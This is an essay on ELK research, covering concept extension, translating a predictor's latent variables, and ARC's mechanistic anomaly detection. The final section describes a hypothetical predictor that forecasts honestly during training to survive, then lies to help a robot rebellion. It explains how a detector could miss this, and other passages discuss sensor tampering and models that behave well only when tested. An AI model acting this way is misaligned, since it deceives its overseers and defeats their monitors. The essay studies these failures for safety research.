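Suppose a method takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled "easy" cases, and returns a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no" but does answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Since that "yes" must be right, we can add the case to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. As long as people can keep finding suitable predictors, the process can continue until it covers every case.

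A few labels would then have produced an oracle. This seems implausible, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. Suppose a surgical plan turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. A method that extended both "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly would need to account for this difference, which isn't in any of the labels. A method that gave no answer in strange cases would need to account for it too, to treat mirroring the dog as too great a change but moving or rotating it as harmless.

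The argument is not a proof, and there are good replies to it. A concept doesn't need an answer for every case, so a reporter could output "ambiguous" and a planner could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". Repeated extension might also level off early, for example at the logical consequences of the labels. And the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes stronger as the set of cases grows. If the set includes cases where the question has no clear meaning, there is already reason to doubt that assumption, so it isn't surprising that it leads to an absurd conclusion.

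The argument also relies on a guarantee with no exceptions. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of admitting a wrong "yes", the chance of completing 900 rounds without one would be 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.01 per cent.

These replies seem right about the theft, since nobody's values affect whether the diamond is gone. But a reporter that outputs "ambiguous" in the right places still needs a standard for when a concept applies, and the labels don't supply one. The guarantee also refers to the true answer, so nobody could prove that a method meets it without first saying what makes an answer true.

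### Knowing it when we see it

People might be able to recognise a correct translation without being able to define one. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility in their example of the aliens who give us the code that simulates our universe. Working out the rules from the inside might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the code and a video of themselves walking around, they might need only a few years to find how the code corresponds to everyday life, and their understanding might then "click into place". If people can recognise a correct translation in this way, they could perhaps use that ability to train a reporter.

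A click is evidence for a translation, because a translation is unlikely to make thousands of separate details fit by luck. But the swapped translation of C = a OR b would also explain every picture and every experiment on the predictor, so it would click just as the intended one does.

In the seventeenth century, Athanasius Kircher confidently published long translations of Egyptian hieroglyphs that were almost entirely imaginary. The scholars who later deciphered hieroglyphs relied heavily on the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and in Greek, a language they could already read. If a theft leaves no trace, the owner of the vault has nothing comparable to check a translation of the predictor's latent variables against.

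Familiar labels make it more likely that a wrong translation will seem right. Christiano and colleagues consider searching for changes to the human's own Bayes net that would improve its forecasts. Such a search might keep the node called "diamond" but change what it stands for. They point out that this could be worse than losing the node if nobody noticed.

A click is also weaker evidence when we search for it. Suppose only one wrong translation in a million would convince a careful team. If the team examines ten candidates, a convincing one is unlikely to be a fluke. But if a training process searches a billion candidates for one that would convince the team, it will have about a thousand convincing wrong translations to find, and at best a few right ones.

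The team's judgment doesn't settle what makes a translation correct. If the correct translation is defined as whatever such a team would accept after enough study, the team can never be wrong. But two teams might accept conflicting translations, and the owner would still want to know which one to trust about the diamond. If the team can be wrong, there must be some further standard for checking its judgment, and that standard is the missing criterion. Human judgment is good enough to reject methods that fail in simple cases like the Game of Life, but it is much weaker support for a translation of a network that nobody understands.

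### Looking for the usual reason

With mechanistic anomaly detection, the owner only needs to know whether a forecast arises for the usual reason, not what any of the predictor's variables mean. The main statement of the idea is the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022).

The owner collects situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. For these inputs, the predictor forecasts millions of pixels that form the same diamond from several angles and barely change over time. The owner then looks for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce such a specific pattern. When the predictor also forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the owner checks whether the explanation still applies.

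Suppose the usual explanation for seeing a diamond on video is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the arrangement was not stable and the explanation fails, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but the robber caused an enormous disturbance and engineered the result to look the same. The Alignment Research Center suggests we could define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the usual explanation intact.

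In the model with two latent variables, this approach succeeds where the structural criteria failed. If a = 1 and b = 0 in every training case, the usual reason for the picture is that a is 1. A theft with a faked picture has a = 0 and b = 1, so the owner can reject the case without naming either variable. The owner's knowledge that the diamond was really there in the training cases breaks the symmetry between a and b, and that knowledge is about the vault, not the predictor.

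A real predictor will have many reasons for forecasting a diamond, and tampering may be one of them. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes choosing a number ε that is larger than the share of the effect that bad reasons could explain. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on the training cases. The owner rejects a new plan if any plausibly good set fails to explain its forecast. Here is an example with invented shares:

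| Why the diamond appears | Share of training cases | Verdict if ε = 0.1% | Verdict if ε = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | Accept | Accept |
| An alarm scares off the thief | 4.95% | Accept | Accept |
| A steel shutter stops the thief | 0.04% | Reject | Accept |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Reject | Reject |

With the looser bound, the owner rejects the shutter because the other reasons cover 99.96 per cent of the effect. A tighter bound solves this, but a defence that never occurred in training has a share of zero, so the owner will reject it whatever the bound is. The method therefore detects rare reasons, whether or not they are bad. In an interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu discuss relating anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the method's core problems.

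The Alignment Research Center suggests fixing this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attempts a theft or a new defence prevents one, both readings are caused by the diamond being safe. If a robber fools the camera and the plate, the readings agree for some other reason. The owner could therefore accept an unusual plan as long as the two readings still have their usual common cause. But people call that cause "the diamond is safe", so finding it inside the predictor amounts to translating the phrase. The predictor may also have no variable for it, because it could compute each reading directly from "no thief" and "the defence works".

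Another suggestion is to delete parts of a plan and see what the predictor forecasts. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but both sensors will show that it is gone, whereas half of a tampering plan may fake the camera's reading but not the plate's. This test can miss a plan to hire someone else to do the tampering, because half of that plan may produce either all of the tampering or none of it. It can also reject an honest plan to protect both sensors from a robber, because half of that plan leaves one sensor exposed.

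Experiments have had mixed results. In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a study of "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The group reported strong results in detecting, without supervision, which of these two ways a model was behaving. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) later tested a range of detectors on quirky models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

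### Explaining a network

ARC needs a theory of explanation to make "the usual reason" precise. It has tried to formalise heuristic arguments, in which one assumes, for example, that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that a complex predictor's weights give rise to lasting objects.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes how this became a set of concrete estimation problems. The aim is to estimate a network's average behavior without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This matters if a model might behave well only when someone is testing it.

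The overview illustrates the idea with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1, for a total score of 60. Sampling is based on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of 60/1,000 = 0.06. A "mechanistic" estimate is based on the presumption that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, so it is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. If the presumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong, but ARC expects there to be an argument that explains the failure and corrects the estimate.

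ARC's matching sampling principle holds that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimate does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that type. An algorithm already beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, when the inputs are normally distributed. It calculates statistics for each layer from those of the previous layer.

Trained networks are harder than random ones because training adds structure. The Alignment Research Center plans to track this structure as it forms, partly because it might be hidden in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible study of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled this way could still have a definite reason for each forecast, but nobody could find it from the weights alone.

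According to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and it lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic". Anomaly detection is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher who wrote the overview cannot say how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has made progress on estimation, but an accurate estimate of how often the picture shows a diamond doesn't distinguish those pictures by why they show one.

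### When are two reasons the same?

Every forecast differs from every other in some detail, so if we describe reasons finely enough, no two forecasts share one and the owner must reject every plan. If we describe them coarsely enough, "because a OR b is 1" covers both the theft and the ordinary day, and the owner rejects nothing. The Alignment Research Center recognises that its method depends crucially on which reasons are allowed. Choosing a set of reasons should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject cases one by one.

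The answer can also depend on how the predictor stores its information. Suppose again that a = 1 and b = 0 in every training case, and that two networks make the same forecasts. The first stores a and b. The second stores a and v = a XOR b, and computes the picture as a OR v. In the second network, a and v are both 1 in every training case, so either one alone explains all the training pictures. The owner must therefore reject any new plan that makes either of them 0.

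| New plan | Network that stores a and b | Network that stores a and v |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, camera sound | Accept | Accept |
| No diamond, tampering | Reject | Reject |
| Diamond, tampering | Accept | Reject |

The owner rejects the theft in both cases, which is a better result than most of the earlier criteria gave. But whether the owner rejects the last plan depends on which variables training happened to produce, even though the vault and the forecasts are the same. So we still need a definition, this time of when two reasons count as the same. This is a smaller problem, because an owner who can tolerate false alarms can choose the finer description and reject more plans. But that doesn't help an owner who needs a new kind of defence to stop an unfamiliar thief.

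The method could miss deception as well as raise false alarms. The Alignment Research Center hopes that it would also expose an AI that only pretends to cooperate. Its example is a predictor that selects whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, the predictor forecasts accurately because it would not otherwise survive. After training, it gives a false forecast to help a robot rebellion. The hope is that the predictor produces these outputs for different reasons. In training, they vary with what it expects the video to show, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, they vary with its strategy. But it is equally true that the predictor produced every output for the same reason, to get more paperclips, and a detector that used this description would not flag the false forecast as unusual.
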